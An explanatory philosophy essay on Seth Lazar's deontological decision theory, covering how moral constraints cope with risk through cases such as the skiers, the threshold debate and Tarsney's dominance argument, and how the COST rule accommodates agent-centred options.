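# Seth Lazar's deontological decision theory and the problem of risk

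## Why risk is a problem for moral constraints

Deontological decision theory is the study of what people may do when they lack some of the relevant facts, assuming that deontology is the right kind of ethics. Deontologists hold that there is more to acting rightly than bringing about the best outcome. An act can be wrong even though it would do more good than any alternative, or permissible even though it would do less. Consequentialists judge an act by its outcome alone, so when they are unsure what will happen, they can work out how likely each outcome is and choose the act that does best on average. Deontologists have had no comparable method. The philosopher Seth Lazar has tried to supply one in a series of papers, several of them from 2017 and 2018. This gap matters because, as Lazar observes in *Duty and Doubt*, people make almost all their moral decisions without the full facts. Firefighters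 light a controlled burn without knowing whether the weather will change, and anyone who drives to the shops for chocolate puts other people at a small risk of serious harm.

### Constraints and missing facts

A constraint is a moral prohibition on a kind of act that holds even when the act would produce more good overall. A standard example is the prohibition on killing one innocent person to use their organs to save five others. Deontologists think such a killing would be wrong even if it were the only way to prevent someone else from committing five murders. Philosophers call a person's reason not to kill "agent-relative" because it has special force against that person's own killings, and the person has no equally strong reason to prevent killings by others.

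Deontologists disagree about how strong constraints are. Absolutists believe that nobody may break certain constraints, whatever good would result. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) gives the examples of Kant on keeping promises and Elizabeth Anscombe on knowingly punishing the innocent. Moderate deontologists believe that constraints are weighty but that enough good can outweigh them. For example, it might be permissible to kill an innocent person to save a thousand people, but not to save five.

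An act is objectively permissible if morality permits it given all the facts, and subjectively permissible if morality permits it given the agent's imperfect information. Suppose the wind is going to turn this afternoon and blow the flames towards town. Lighting the burn this morning is then objectively wrong, but it may be subjectively permissible if nobody had any reason to expect the change. Lazar seeks a criterion of subjective permissibility, a set of conditions that identifies which acts people may do given the information they had and explains why they may do them. He does not promise a formula that a firefighter could apply when deciding whether to light the burn.

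Sometimes a person subjectively ought to do something other than the act most likely to be objectively right, as an example that the philosopher Frank Jackson published in 1991 shows. Jill, a doctor, has a patient with a minor skin complaint and three drugs to choose from. Drug A will relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure the patient completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which. She plainly ought to prescribe drug A, even though it is certain not to be the best choice.

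The usual explanation is that drug A has the highest expected utility. An act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* assigns +100 to a complete cure, +90 to partial relief and −100 to death. If B and C are equally likely to be the cure, each has an expected utility of (0.5 × 100) + (0.5 × −100) = 0, while drug A has 90. "Utility" here means only how strongly the reasons favour an outcome, and those reasons need not be about good consequences. A deontologist could assign a large negative utility to any outcome in which the agent has killed someone. Much of the debate is about whether a deontologist should do that.

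### The skier on the slope

Jackson and Michael Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, used uncertainty about the facts to argue against absolutism. In their case, a skier is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten innocent people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him dead. The absolutist they consider holds that one ought to kill a culpable attacker in defence of others, but must never kill an innocent person, even one who unknowingly endangers others. The question is whether you may shoot the skier when you do not know whether he is trying to kill the ten or has simply not noticed them.

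Not every absolutist would accept the story's moral premises. Huemer points out that Anscombe and Robert Nozick, among others, would hesitate to condemn killing an innocent person who poses a deadly threat. He prefers the example of a criminal trial, which has the same structure but involves a much less controversial prohibition, the one against punishing the innocent. Anyone who thinks that prohibition is absolute has to decide how sure of guilt a court must be before it punishes someone.

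A very strict absolutist would forbid the shot if there were any chance that the skier was innocent. By that standard, no court could convict anyone, and nobody could drive a friend to the airport, since every car journey carries some risk of killing a pedestrian. An absolute ban on risking a broken promise would go further and forbid every act, because every act has a tiny probability of breaking a promise you once made and have forgotten.

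Some absolutists would reply that their constraint covers only intentional killing. Under the doctrine of double effect, it can be permissible to cause harm as a foreseen side effect even where it would be wrong to aim at it. The driver does not aim to hit the pedestrian, so perhaps driving carries no risk of violating the constraint. Huemer reports that Jackson and Smith doubt people can be certain even of their own intentions, but Huemer's own objection seems to rule out this reply in the skier case.

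The person who shoots the skier intends to kill him but does not know whether he is innocent. The doctrine does not help determine how likely his innocence must be for the shot to be wrong.

If the constraint instead applies only when the agent is certain of breaking it, you may shoot a skier who is 99 per cent likely to be innocent, provided enough lives depend on it. The constraint would also almost never apply, because people are almost never certain of anything. Huemer calls such an absolute prohibition "impotent and pointless", which seems fair.

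An absolutist might also keep the expected utility formula and give wrongful killing a value of minus infinity. But minus infinity multiplied by one in a billion is still minus infinity, so an act with a tiny risk of wrongful killing would be as bad as murder. Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, calls this result "Pascalian paralysis" and adds that if fulfilling an absolute duty is worth plus infinity, and every option has some chance of fulfilling a duty and some chance of violating one, then every option's expected utility is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

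That leaves the threshold view, on which a constraint forbids an act only if the probability that the act breaks it is high enough. This view fits ordinary practice, since courts convict on less than certainty, but any particular threshold looks arbitrary. Tarsney imagines someone who may have promised to help a friend paint her house and who would rather go to a ball game. It is hard to see why a 27 per cent chance of having promised should leave him entirely free to go when a 28 per cent chance would forbid it. Jackson and Smith (2016) raise the same objection in *The Implementation Problem for Deontology*. A defender can partly answer it by pointing out that many sensible rules have to draw a line somewhere, but the other objection to thresholds is harder to answer.

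### Two skiers

In a two-skier version of the case, a second skier is heading down a different path and is about to bury a different group of ten. You may shoot a skier only if you are at least 95 per cent confident that he is guilty, and each skier is 96 per cent likely to be guilty, independently of the other. Considered separately, each shot is permissible. But the probability that both skiers are guilty is 0.96 × 0.96, or about 0.92. If the 95 per cent threshold also applies to the pair of shots, you may not shoot both.

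This conflicts with agglomeration, the principle that if morality permits or requires each of two acts, it should also permit or require doing both. This simple version has exceptions. In Huemer's example, a technician can defuse a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue one, but the bomb explodes if she cuts both. So he restricts the principle to cases where each act is appropriate whether or not the agent does the other. The skier case meets this condition because shooting one skier has no effect on the guilt of the other or on the people below him.

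Jackson and Smith also rebut the reply that one should judge each shot by itself. A marksman good enough to kill both skiers with a single bullet would perform only one act, with a risk of nearly 8 per cent of killing somebody innocent, and the threshold would forbid it. It is hard to believe that the marksman may kill the two men with two bullets but not with one.

The absolutist could accept the result and limit the total risk a person runs over a whole series of acts. This sounds tolerable for two skiers, but Huemer applies it to the courts. If the limit on the risk of punishing an innocent person is 5 per cent, it forbids even a legal system that convicts only when the chance of innocence is 1 in 20,000, because over a million convictions at about that level of risk the system is practically certain to punish someone innocent. If each juror instead has to count only the risks that he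 or she has personally run, the standard of proof varies with the juror's history. Newcomers could convict at 95 per cent confidence, while jurors who had once convicted a defendant with a 4 per cent chance of innocence would need 99 per cent.

### Counting risks person by person

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty*, defend the threshold view by applying the threshold to each individual's risk. They argue that the view escapes the objection if the constraint rests on what an individual is entitled to object to. Each skier can object to his own 4 per cent chance of dying innocent. That chance is the same whether or not you shoot the other man, and whether you use one bullet or two, so the threshold permits both shots. It can also permit a large legal system that is nearly certain to punish some innocent people each year, since such a system may expose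 any given person to only a small risk.

The problem recurs when two acts put the same person at risk. If each act has an independent 4 per cent chance of violating that person's rights, together they have a chance of nearly 8 per cent, so a 5 per cent limit again permits each act but forbids the pair. Huemer makes this point, as do Jackson and Smith in their 2016 chapter. Huemer grants that such cases are rarer, and a defender might accept them.

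His other counterexample is a stronger objection to the person-by-person rule. A soldier in a just war can end it by any of several means, saving many times more lives than he takes, and the limit on the risk of wronging any one person is 10 per cent. He could shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent non-combatant. Or he could have a computer pick at random one of ten enemy cities, each with a million innocent inhabitants, and destroy it with a nuclear missile. The rule forbids the shooting but allows the missile, which is certain to kill a million innocent people, because each inhabitant of the ten cities faces a risk of exactly 10 per cent. One could add a separate limit on the chance of wronging anyone at all, but that is the same total risk that caused the problem in the case of the two skiers.

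### Tarsney's threshold

Tarsney returns to the complaint about arbitrariness and tries to derive a threshold from a principle that almost everyone accepts. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a strictly better chance of reaching some level. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The tails ticket dominates because it gives the same chance of winning at least $1 and a better chance of winning $2. It is hard to think of a reason to prefer the heads ticket, even though it pays more if the coin lands heads.

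The same reasoning applies to the man who may have promised to paint. For an absolutist, breaking a promise is the worst outcome and keeping one is the best. The other two outcomes fall between these. Tarsney values an afternoon of painting that the man did not owe at +5, and a ball game that he was free to attend at +20. The comparison below assumes that the chance he promised is exactly one half.

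| Chance of an outcome at least as good as | If he paints | If he goes to the game |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a promise | 1 | 1 |
| Painting without having promised (+5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Going to the game without having promised (+20) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Keeping a promise | 0.5 | 0 |

Painting never does worse in these comparisons and sometimes does better, so it dominates and he ought to paint. If the chance of a promise falls to 0.49, the game gives a 0.51 chance of doing at least as well as +20, while painting gives a 0.49 chance, so neither option dominates. The threshold of one half follows from the reasoning and doesn't have to be chosen separately. Because the argument uses only the order of the outcomes, it works even if the best and worst of them have infinite value.

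The result is elegant, but a threshold of one half is very lax. As Tarsney himself says, a judge surely cannot stop worrying about punishing the innocent just because the probability of doing so is 0.49 rather than 0.51. The threshold drops to 0.4 if the man's team has a one in three chance of losing the game and he would hate to watch that. But in these simple cases it does not depend on how serious the wrong is, so a white lie and a killing are treated alike. Tarsney replies that dominance sets only a minimum, and that deontologists are free to add stricter principles for graver constraints. They are, but each stricter threshold would need its own justification and would face the same complaint of arbitrariness.

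The lax threshold doesn't solve the agglomeration problem either. If each skier is 96 per cent likely to be guilty, the chance of killing at least one innocent person still passes one half, but at seventeen skiers instead of two. Tarsney therefore adds a principle he calls Minimalism: probabilities determine the status of single choices only, and the status of a combination of choices depends on the status of its parts. So if each of two shots is right, firing both is right. He argues that this suits deontology. A deontologist will not tell one lie now even to avoid telling five equally bad lies later, and someone who refuses to trade off wrongs across different choices does not need a combined score.

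If the marksman kills both skiers with a single bullet, Tarsney says that he still makes two choices, whether to kill the first and whether to kill the second, and happens to carry them out with one movement. That is plausible as long as he could also have shot either man alone. But if he has to kill both or neither, he faces one choice, and the combined risk counts. He may therefore fire the single bullet only if he could also have shot the men separately, even though the skiers, the risks and the twenty people below are the same in either case. Tarsney admits that this is "extremely counterintuitive".

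He accepts this consequence because he thinks every absolutist must accept one at least as bad. Suppose a person may run a 1 per cent risk of killing someone innocent in order to save ten people. Then a thousand people may each do so, with different potential victims and different groups to save. If they may, one person may do it a thousand times over a lifetime, or all at once by pressing a thousand buttons, or by pressing one master button that has the same effect. And if so, surely that person may press the master button when it is the only button there is. It is then all but certain (about 99.996 per cent) that somebody innocent will die, and on average ten will. It can hardly matter if the number is fixed at exactly ten, or if the person pressing the button learns their names. But that is killing ten innocent people for certain to save ten thousand, which absolutism forbids. Tarsney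 thinks the least bad step for an absolutist to reject is the removal of the separate buttons. He may well be right, but rejecting that step still makes a grave moral question depend on how many buttons there are.

A moderate deontologist does not need to draw a line anywhere, since ten thousand lives may be enough to outweigh the constraint. Huemer recommends this solution. If the certainty of doing wrong gives a reason of finite weight W against an act, then a probability p of doing wrong gives a reason of weight p × W, which grows steadily with the risk, without a threshold. Lazar takes this kind of approach to the skier cases, weighing constraints by their probability. Tarsney objects that it "gives up most of what was distinctive about deontology". That objection will trouble absolutists more than moderates, who already accept that constraints can be outweighed.

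## Weighing constraints by their probability

Weighing a constraint by the probability of breaking it uses the same calculation as expected utility theory, but the usual arguments for that calculation have little appeal for deontologists. In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar gives up two of them.

The more familiar argument is that people who maximise expected utility do better in the long run, much as a casino loses money on some nights but makes a profit over the year. A deontologist doesn't think an act is permissible just because acting that way leads to better results over time.

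The other argument relies on representation theorems, which show that if a person's choices between gambles obey certain rules of consistency, those choices maximise the expected value of some utility function. But the theorems start from whatever preferences a person has, so they don't determine which preferences she should have. As Lazar remarks, someone can be "a consistent moral monster". Deontologists may also reject some of the rules. Continuity, for example, requires a person to be willing to trade any sure thing against some probability of any other thing, which an absolutist about killing may refuse to do.

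Lazar keeps two theses, Ranking and Linear Discounting. According to Ranking, we can compare the reasons for and against an act, at least roughly, within a given dimension of strength. He allows for more than one dimension because a reason may justify an act without making it obligatory. Under Linear Discounting, a reason counts in direct proportion to the probability that it applies, so a reason that would weigh 200 if it certainly applied weighs 20 if the chance is one in ten. Neither thesis implies that people must always choose the act with the greatest expected weight, and Lazar rejects that rule.

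### Constraints as reasons

Expected utility theory usually assigns numbers to outcomes, which makes deontologists suspicious. If a killing is a bad outcome, two killings are presumably worse, and it seems to follow that you should kill one person to stop somebody else from killing two. Lazar avoids this by asking how strongly reasons support an act in a given state of the world. Some of those reasons are agent-relative, including the reason not to kill and a father's special reason to save his own drowning son.

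Suppose killing an innocent person weighs −200 for the killer and saving a life weighs 1. Killing one person to prevent two killings by others then comes to −200 + 2 = −198, so refusing is the better act. The weights include the constraint, so the decision rule doesn't need a special clause for it.

In *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, Tenenbaum (2017) doubts that agent-relative rules about what happens can explain constraints. If the aim is to stop a certain kind of thing from happening, it is puzzling why it should matter so much that *I* would bring it about, and would do so now rather than later. If a woman had equally strong reason to prevent each of her own killings, present or future, she would have to kill one person today to keep herself from killing two next year. To avoid this, Lazar would have to tie the reason to the present act as well as to the agent. He could easily write this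 into the weights, but it would be harder to explain. Still, Lazar's reasons are reasons for and against acts, so his view is closer to Tenenbaum's than the objection suggests.

One could work out how wrong each act would be in each possible state and then choose the act with the least expected wrongness. Alternatively, one could use the probabilities to discount the reasons behind those verdicts. Lazar (2019) argues in *Deontological Decision Theory and the Grounds of Subjective Permissibility* that discounting reasons suits deontology better.

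A simple case supports him. Suppose a sea rescue is so dangerous that nobody has a duty to attempt it, and there is a one in a million chance that the attempt would kill a bystander and so turn out to have been wrong. Staying on the beach would not be wrong in any state, so its expected wrongness is zero. The rescue's expected wrongness is slightly more than zero, so a rule of minimising expected wrongness forbids it. This rule leaves out the drowning person's life because nobody had a duty to save it, whereas discounting reasons by their probability would include it.

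### Reasons that seem incomparable

Ranking is a modest thesis. It does not require that reasons be precisely comparable or that their weights add up, and it allows one reason to cancel or amplify another. But it excludes incomparability, where neither of two reasons is weightier and they are not even roughly equal.

Lazar imagines a parliament that is about to allow resource extraction in a national park. You can prevent this only by setting off an explosive that will kill an innocent person. If the park's beauty and the person's life are incomparable, you can't rationally weigh one against the other, which is already hard to believe. Lazar then argues that the same problem arises for risky choices. Suppose the explosive has only a 1 per cent chance of killing anyone, and you judge that saving the park outweighs that risk. As the risk increases, the two will become roughly equal at some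 point, say at 30 per cent. A certain death must then be at least as weighty as the park, so the two were comparable after all. Anyone who insists that they are incomparable must therefore also hold that the park is incomparable with even the tiniest risk of death. Since almost any choice might involve incomparable reasons, the result would be "total paralysis".

The weak step is the assumption that rising risk must reach a point of rough equality. Someone could hold that the park outweighs a 1 per cent risk, but that at some higher level the two become incomparable and remain so up to certainty. On this view incomparability is limited to a band of higher risks, and people can still make decisions about small ones. Lazar could reply that this band is what he means by rough equality, in which case there is little left to disagree about. His argument works well against someone who thinks that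 no amount of one thing can be weighed against any amount of another. It is much weaker against milder views, though Ranking may not need more than that.

### Why in direct proportion?

Linear Discounting is harder to defend, as Lazar admits. Graham Oddie and Peter Milne argued in 1991 that an extra 0.01 of probability should matter equally whether it raises the chance of an outcome from 0.1 to 0.11 or from 0.9 to 0.91. Lazar agrees with the conclusion but calls their argument "table-thumping", and he offers two arguments of his own.

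One objection applies to theories that give special significance to certain levels of probability, for instance by ignoring very unlikely states. Suppose a firefighter may ignore any state with a probability below 0.01, and there is a 0.05 chance that the weather will turn against her. She can divide "the weather turns" into ten more specific possibilities, by wind speed and direction, each with a probability of 0.005. She may then ignore all ten and light the fire.

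She might answer that some ways of dividing up the possibilities are better than others. Barrington (2022) gives an example in *Deontological decision theory* that this answer does not cover. Two military commanders, Boris and Doris, want to test identical missiles, and each may ignore states with a probability below 0.003. Each missile has a 0.004 chance of going astray. Boris's would hit a building with 100 civilians in it, while Doris's would hit a building with either 99 or 101, each with a probability of 0.002. So Doris may fire but Boris must not, although no moral difference between the two tests could justify this.

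This is a good objection to ignoring improbable states, but it does not apply to the threshold view from the skier cases. That view limits an act's *total* probability of wronging someone, which is 0.004 for both commanders however one divides the states. Barrington also points out that such a limit avoids the problem. The remaining objections to the threshold view are that it is arbitrary and has trouble with agglomeration.

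Another of Barrington's cases gives a better reason to count small risks. A clinician may ignore any risk of death below one in 500,000. She has an ordinary dose of vaccine, which has a one in 100 million chance of killing the patient, and a dose that she has turned pink with a chemical, for fun, which is a hundred times more dangerous. Both risks fall below the limit, so if she ignores them she has no reason to prefer the ordinary dose, though plainly she ought to use it. A limit on total risk has the same problem unless something else takes account of the risks below the limit. Linear Discounting avoids the problem by counting the pink dose's risk a hundred times as heavily as the ordinary dose's.

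Lazar's other argument begins from the fact that an expected weight is a probability multiplied by a weight. A theory can adjust the product by changing either factor, so a theory with Linear Discounting can reach all the same verdicts as one without it. Lazar thinks that probabilities should reflect what the agent has reason to believe and weights should reflect what she has reason to do, so an adjustment made for moral reasons belongs in the weights.

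Lazar's example is a soldier who kills an innocent person. Lazar thinks this killing is a worse wrong the more likely it was, when she acted, that the victim was innocent, because taking a bigger risk with someone's life shows him more disrespect. Suppose the killing weighs −110 if the chance of innocence was 10 per cent and −190 if it was 90 per cent. The expected weights are then −11 and −171. The larger risk is nine times as likely to wrong the victim but counts more than fifteen times as heavily. This is consistent with Linear Discounting, because each weight is still multiplied by its probability.

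To a large extent, this makes the thesis trivially true. If weights can vary with probability in any way, even the threshold view is consistent with Linear Discounting, because a wrongful killing could be given no weight when the chance of innocence was below 5 per cent and an enormous weight when it was higher. Lazar also requires every such variation to have a moral explanation. It would be very hard to explain why imposing a 4.9 per cent risk shows the victim no disrespect while imposing a 5.1 per cent risk shows him a great deal. But that is the old objection that thresholds are arbitrary, and Linear Discounting does not strengthen it.

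Lazar's move also takes him further from orthodox decision theory than the name "Linear Discounting" suggests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the orthodox theory does not let the utility of an act in a given state depend on how probable that state was. Many deontologists would be happy to drop this restriction. They may still think that someone who recklessly endangers another person violates that person's rights, even if by luck she does no harm. But without the restriction, the theory rules out much less.

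### The two skiers again

The weights matter most in the case of the two skiers, each of whom is 96 per cent likely to be guilty. As before, saving ten people counts as 10 and killing an innocent person counts as −200.

| Choice | People saved | Expected weight of killing the innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot one skier | 10 | 0.04 × −200 = −8 | 2 |
| Shoot both, with two bullets | 20 | 2 × −8 = −16 | 4 |
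| Shoot both, with one bullet | 20 | 2 × −8 = −16 | 4 |

If one shot is worth taking, so are two, and the number of bullets makes no difference. If each skier had a 6 per cent chance of being innocent, one shot would be worth −2 and both −4, so the verdicts would still agree. The break-even point of 5 per cent follows from the stakes and doesn't have to be stipulated. With twenty people below each skier, it would rise to 10 per cent.

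The same method handles Tenenbaum's case against the person-by-person threshold of Aboodi and colleagues. Suppose that if you drive to the shop for running shoes, your car will release a virus that is almost certain to kill one person somewhere in the world. Each person's risk is only about one in seven billion, which is surely low enough to satisfy any threshold for individuals. But together the risks add up to one expected death, with a weight of about −200, and the benefit of a pair of running shoes cannot outweigh that.

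This assumes that the weights add up across acts, which Ranking does not guarantee. Suppose that saving a second group of ten counts for only 5. Either shot alone still comes to 10 − 8 = 2, but the two together come to 15 − 16 = −1. This is not a serious problem for Lazar, because once you have fired one shot, the other is no longer worth firing, and Huemer's restricted version of agglomeration does not cover such cases.

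Lazar's own view about disrespect causes more trouble. Imagine two rescues that each save ten people and each carry an independent 4 per cent chance of killing the same innocent bystander. Suppose killing him weighs −240 if the act carries a 4 per cent risk and −280 if it carries a risk of nearly 8 per cent. If you start each rescue by pulling its own lever, each act comes to 10 − 9.6 = 0.4, whether or not you pull the other lever. But if a single lever starts both rescues, its risk is 7.84 per cent and the total is about 20 − 22 = −2. So you may start both rescues with two levers but not with a single one, which is the marksman's problem again. Lazar could avoid it by making disrespect depend on the total risk that a person imposes on someone over several acts, but he would then have to say which acts to count together.

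The weights also have to be finite. If killing an innocent person has a weight of −200, it becomes the better act once it saves more than 200 others, and a larger finite weight would only raise that threshold. An infinite weight would bring back the paralysis that Tarsney describes. So this solution works for moderate deontologists, but absolutists cannot use it to answer Jackson and Smith's objection unless one of the attempts to build an absolute rule out of finite weights succeeds.

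### Does ignorance change what you can do?

Tenenbaum objects to the whole method, which he calls the "multiplicative model". The term covers any view that determines what is subjectively right from the product of probabilities and values. The deontologists he defends begin instead with rules about kinds of act, such as "do not kill" or "keep your promises". People comply with these rules by acting intentionally, and a person can usually do something intentionally only if she knows she can do it. When she lacks that knowledge, she has different acts to choose from, rather than the same choice with probabilities attached.

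In Tenenbaum's example, a man has promised his wife to do something but cannot remember what. A promise to buy yogurt is slightly more likely than any other particular promise. Tenenbaum holds that keeping the promise is not an act open to the man. He can buy yogurt in the hope of keeping it, but that is a different act. The rule about promises requires him to find out what he promised, and if he cannot, it no longer applies to him, though he may owe his wife an apology. Tenenbaum thinks it implausible that the man ought to buy yogurt just because this has the highest "expected promise keeping".

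That seems right about yogurt, but Lazar can explain why: the stakes and the probability are both low, so the man has only a weak reason to buy it. Suppose instead that he promised to collect a friend's small child from one of two railway stations, but cannot remember which and has no way to ask. He thinks the north station is twice as likely, and he has time to reach only one. Surely he ought to go to the north station. Tenenbaum can call this a different duty, perhaps a duty to try to keep the promise. But how strong that duty is, and which station he should go to, still depend on the two factors Lazar multiplies: how likely each station is and what might happen to the child.

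Tenenbaum anticipates the objection that his view merely restates the multiplicative model. He replies that "endangering" someone is a distinct kind of act, not just a certain level of probability. In his example, he is such a bad shot that he might be more likely to kill a man by driving him home than by firing at him from ten metres away, yet only the shooting counts as endangering him. Lazar can accommodate this, since he thinks that an agent's intentions and manner of acting can affect the strength of her reasons. But he would again be relying on his freedom to adjust the weights, and Tenenbaum is right that a formula can match our verdicts without explaining them.

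High-stakes cases are harder for Tenenbaum to explain. He imagines a man who charges children to pet his llama. The owner knows that the llama does not spit, so he may let a girl called Laura pet it, even though she hates being spat on. Then he learns that Laura is allergic to llama saliva and would be in agony for the rest of her life if the llama spat on her. Now he should probably refuse. Tenenbaum suggests that the owner no longer knows that the llama won't spit. It is odd that Laura's allergy should affect what the owner knows about his llama, though some philosophers do think that knowledge depends on the stakes in this way. Lazar has a simpler explanation, which is that the chance of spitting is the same but the harm is much worse.

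The rule Tenenbaum considers for killing in self-defence is also very strict. You may kill an attacker if you know that he is culpable, and otherwise killing is absolutely forbidden. If you know that each of two attackers is culpable, you may kill both, without adding up any probabilities. But if the same rule covers the defence of others, and 96 per cent confidence is not enough for knowledge, you may not shoot either skier, however many people the avalanches will kill.

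Tenenbaum recognises that a problem like the one about agglomeration returns over a long war, where a soldier may know each time she kills someone that he is an aggressor and still be almost sure that she will eventually make a mistake. He responds that a series of acts can be wrong even when each act is permissible. He compares a careful cyclist who rides to a concert because the risk of a bad accident is small, but decides not to cycle to a job at the same venue every day for ten years because the total risk is too high. Many sensible people would choose as she does. But if the benefits and risks of the rides simply add up, Lazar's method implies that if she is willing to take one ride, she should be willing to take them all. Lazar cannot easily give up this feature of his method, because it also allowed him to treat one shot and two alike. He thinks that moral philosophy still needs a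 theory of how to act rightly over a sequence of choices.

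## Permissions to do less than the best

Deontologists cannot simply require people to choose the act with the greatest expected weight, because they think people are often permitted to do less than the best. In an example from Lazar, you have the last ticket to a play, and someone else would enjoy it somewhat more than you. The outcome would be slightly better if you gave the ticket away, but you are permitted to keep it.

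People may also give up their own interests for the sake of something worth less. In *Moral Status and Agent-Centred Options*, Lazar imagines two people crossing a desert with one last drop of water. The larger one is more dehydrated and would benefit more from the water, but he may give it to his companion. People may even order the takeaway meal they will enjoy less, which benefits nobody. Permissions of both kinds are agent-centred options, which let people favour or sacrifice their own interests when doing so is morally worse overall.

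### Why changing the weights is not enough

Lazar fits constraints into decision theory by giving agent-relative reasons extra weight, but he argued in 2017 that adjusting the values cannot be enough for options, and that the decision rule has to change. Suppose the play is worth 10 to you and 12 to the other person, and you may count your own pleasure double. Keeping the ticket then scores 20 and giving it away scores 12, so if you must choose the act with the highest score, you may not give it away. If you instead count your pleasure at 1.2 times its value, the two acts tie and you may do either. But if the other person would enjoy the play even slightly more, you must give the ticket away.

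In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar uses three trolley cases to show what has gone wrong:

- A runaway trolley will kill ten strangers unless you divert it onto a track where it will kill two others. You may divert it.
- One trolley is heading for ten strangers and another for your son. You can stop either one harmlessly, but not both. You may save your son.
- A trolley is heading for your son, and you can save him only by diverting it onto two strangers. You may not divert it.

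If moral strength were measured on a single scale, these verdicts would be incoherent. Saving ten would matter more than not killing two, and saving your son would matter more than saving ten, so saving your son would have to matter more than not killing two. The verdicts seem to hold under moderate changes in the numbers, which counts against the reply that each choice is a near tie.

Lazar concludes that reasons have two kinds of strength. A reason's justifying strength is its power to make an act permissible, and its requiring strength is its power to make it wrong not to do the act. The reason to save ten people has more justifying strength than the reason not to kill two, since it can justify killing the two. But the reason not to kill two has more requiring strength, since it can require you to let your son die, and the reason to save ten cannot.

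A single scale with a rule of choosing the best would produce only requirements and ties, so it would not explain why you may save either your son or the ten. This would be true even if, as a defender of the single scale could say, killing the two strangers counts more heavily against you when you do it for your own child. Lazar allows reasons to interact in such ways.

### The rule Lazar proposes

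Lazar's replacement for the rule of always choosing the best is called COST. According to Lazar and Graham (2019), in *Deontological decision theory and lesser-evil options*, an act is subjectively permissible if and only if it meets one of these conditions:

- (a) No alternative is expectedly better.
- (b) Every expectedly better alternative either
  - (i) has an unreasonable extra expected cost to the agent, or
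  - (ii) is better only because of how the agent can expect to benefit.

One act is expectedly better than another if it has a greater expected weight, which already accounts for constraints. Condition (a) means the expectedly best act is always permissible.

Clause (i) covers favouring options and depends on how the agent's extra loss from the better act compares with the extra good it does. You may keep the theatre ticket if losing the evening is too much to ask for such a small gain to someone else. Clause (ii) covers sacrificing options. It would be better if the dehydrated man drank the water himself, but only because he would benefit, so he may give it away. "Benefit" here has to mean the agent's own well-being. Otherwise, parents would be permitted to neglect their children's interests just because they care about them.

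The condition must hold for every better act, so the original act is wrong if even one better act requires only a reasonable sacrifice from the agent and is better for some reason besides the agent's own benefit.

Lazar gives two arguments that people have these options. In *Moral Status and Agent-Centred Options*, he argues that if I had to give up any amount of well-being whenever someone else would gain slightly more, I would matter only as a place where well-being occurs. He thinks morality cannot treat people that way, because they matter unconditionally. In *Self-Ownership and Agent-Centered Options* (2020), he argues that people own their interests and are therefore entitled to a say in whether those interests count for or against an act. This second argument explains clause (ii) especially well. Neither argument alone determines how much more weight people may give their own interests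 than other people's.

### A burning building

In *Accommodating Options* (2019), Lazar applies a version of COST for cases where the facts are known to a fire that will kill ten strangers if you stay outside. Through door A you can save one of them without being hurt. Through door B you can save that person and three others, but you will be moderately bruised. Through door C you can save all ten, but you will suffer third-degree burns over your whole body.

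Lazar thinks using door B is "the least you can do". Saving three more lives is worth a few bruises, so staying outside and using door A are both wrong. Door C is better still, but saving six more lives is not enough to require you to suffer such terrible burns, so using it is beyond the call of duty.

Now suppose you are unsure whether you will be burned. For illustration, let the burns count as a burden of 100, and suppose that a burden of up to 30 is reasonable to save six more lives. Door C involves the same bruises as door B, so the risk of burns is the only extra burden.

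| Probability of burns at door C | Extra expected cost | Door C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Optional |
| 0.5 | 50 | Optional |
| 0.3 | 30 | Required |
| 0.1 | 10 | Required |

Once the probability of burns falls to 0.3, door B becomes wrong, even though nothing about door B has changed. Uncertainty about the good you can do matters too. If you had an even chance of reaching the other six people, the expected gain would be three lives. If the sacrifice you can reasonably be required to make falls in proportion, the limit becomes 15, and door C is required only if the probability of burns is 0.15 or less.

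This calculation treats a 30 per cent chance of dreadful burns as equivalent to an injury that is certain but less than a third as bad. Many people would be more cautious with their own bodies, and it is not obvious that morality should forbid this. COST could allow for such caution if fear of a very bad outcome increased the cost, but someone would have to defend that adjustment.

### Satisficing and dual rankings

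A satisficing theory gives people options by requiring them to do enough good, rather than the most good. In its simplest form, it lets you destroy something valuable for no reason, provided that enough value remains. In 2010 Jason Rogers proposed a version that avoids this problem. An act that does the most good is always permitted. Any other act must leave the world above a threshold and no worse than before, and there must be no alternative that does appreciably more good without leaving the agent significantly worse off.

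*Accommodating Options* objects that this still leaves too little room for sacrifice. Someone who tears a muscle by lifting weights carelessly has made the world worse, so on Rogers's theory he has acted wrongly as well as stupidly. Someone who could holiday in Fiji or Belgium, and would enjoy Fiji appreciably more, has a moral duty to go to Fiji. And if none of a person's options reaches the threshold, she must do the most good, even if that means dying to save someone whose life would go only slightly better than hers. The theory also doesn't explain where the threshold comes from. In the burning building case, COST sets the least you may do by comparing costs with lives saved, though it needs a judgement about which costs are reasonable.

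Douglas Portmore's dual-ranking view is a stronger rival. Portmore ranks acts by the agent's moral reasons, and separately by all of the agent's reasons, including self-interest. An act is wrong only if some alternative is better on both rankings. He holds that your own interests give other people moral reasons to help you, but give you no moral reasons. Giving away the theatre ticket is therefore morally better than keeping it but not better overall, so you may do either. In *Dual-ranking act-consequentialism*, Portmore argues that no theory with a single ranking can accommodate such options, or acts beyond the call of duty.

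Lazar's main counterexample involves manna from heaven, which neither of us has a claim to. It would give me 100 units of happiness if I took it, or you 10 if I left it for you. Lazar thinks it is morally better for me to take it, since I would benefit much more, but that I may leave it for you. Portmore has two ways to respond, and Lazar finds both unattractive. If my happiness gives me no moral reason, then leaving the manna is morally better, and taking it is a kind of permitted selfishness. If there is instead a moral reason to put the manna to its best use, then taking it is better on both rankings, and I am not permitted to leave it for you. COST permits me to leave it, since only my own benefit makes taking it better.

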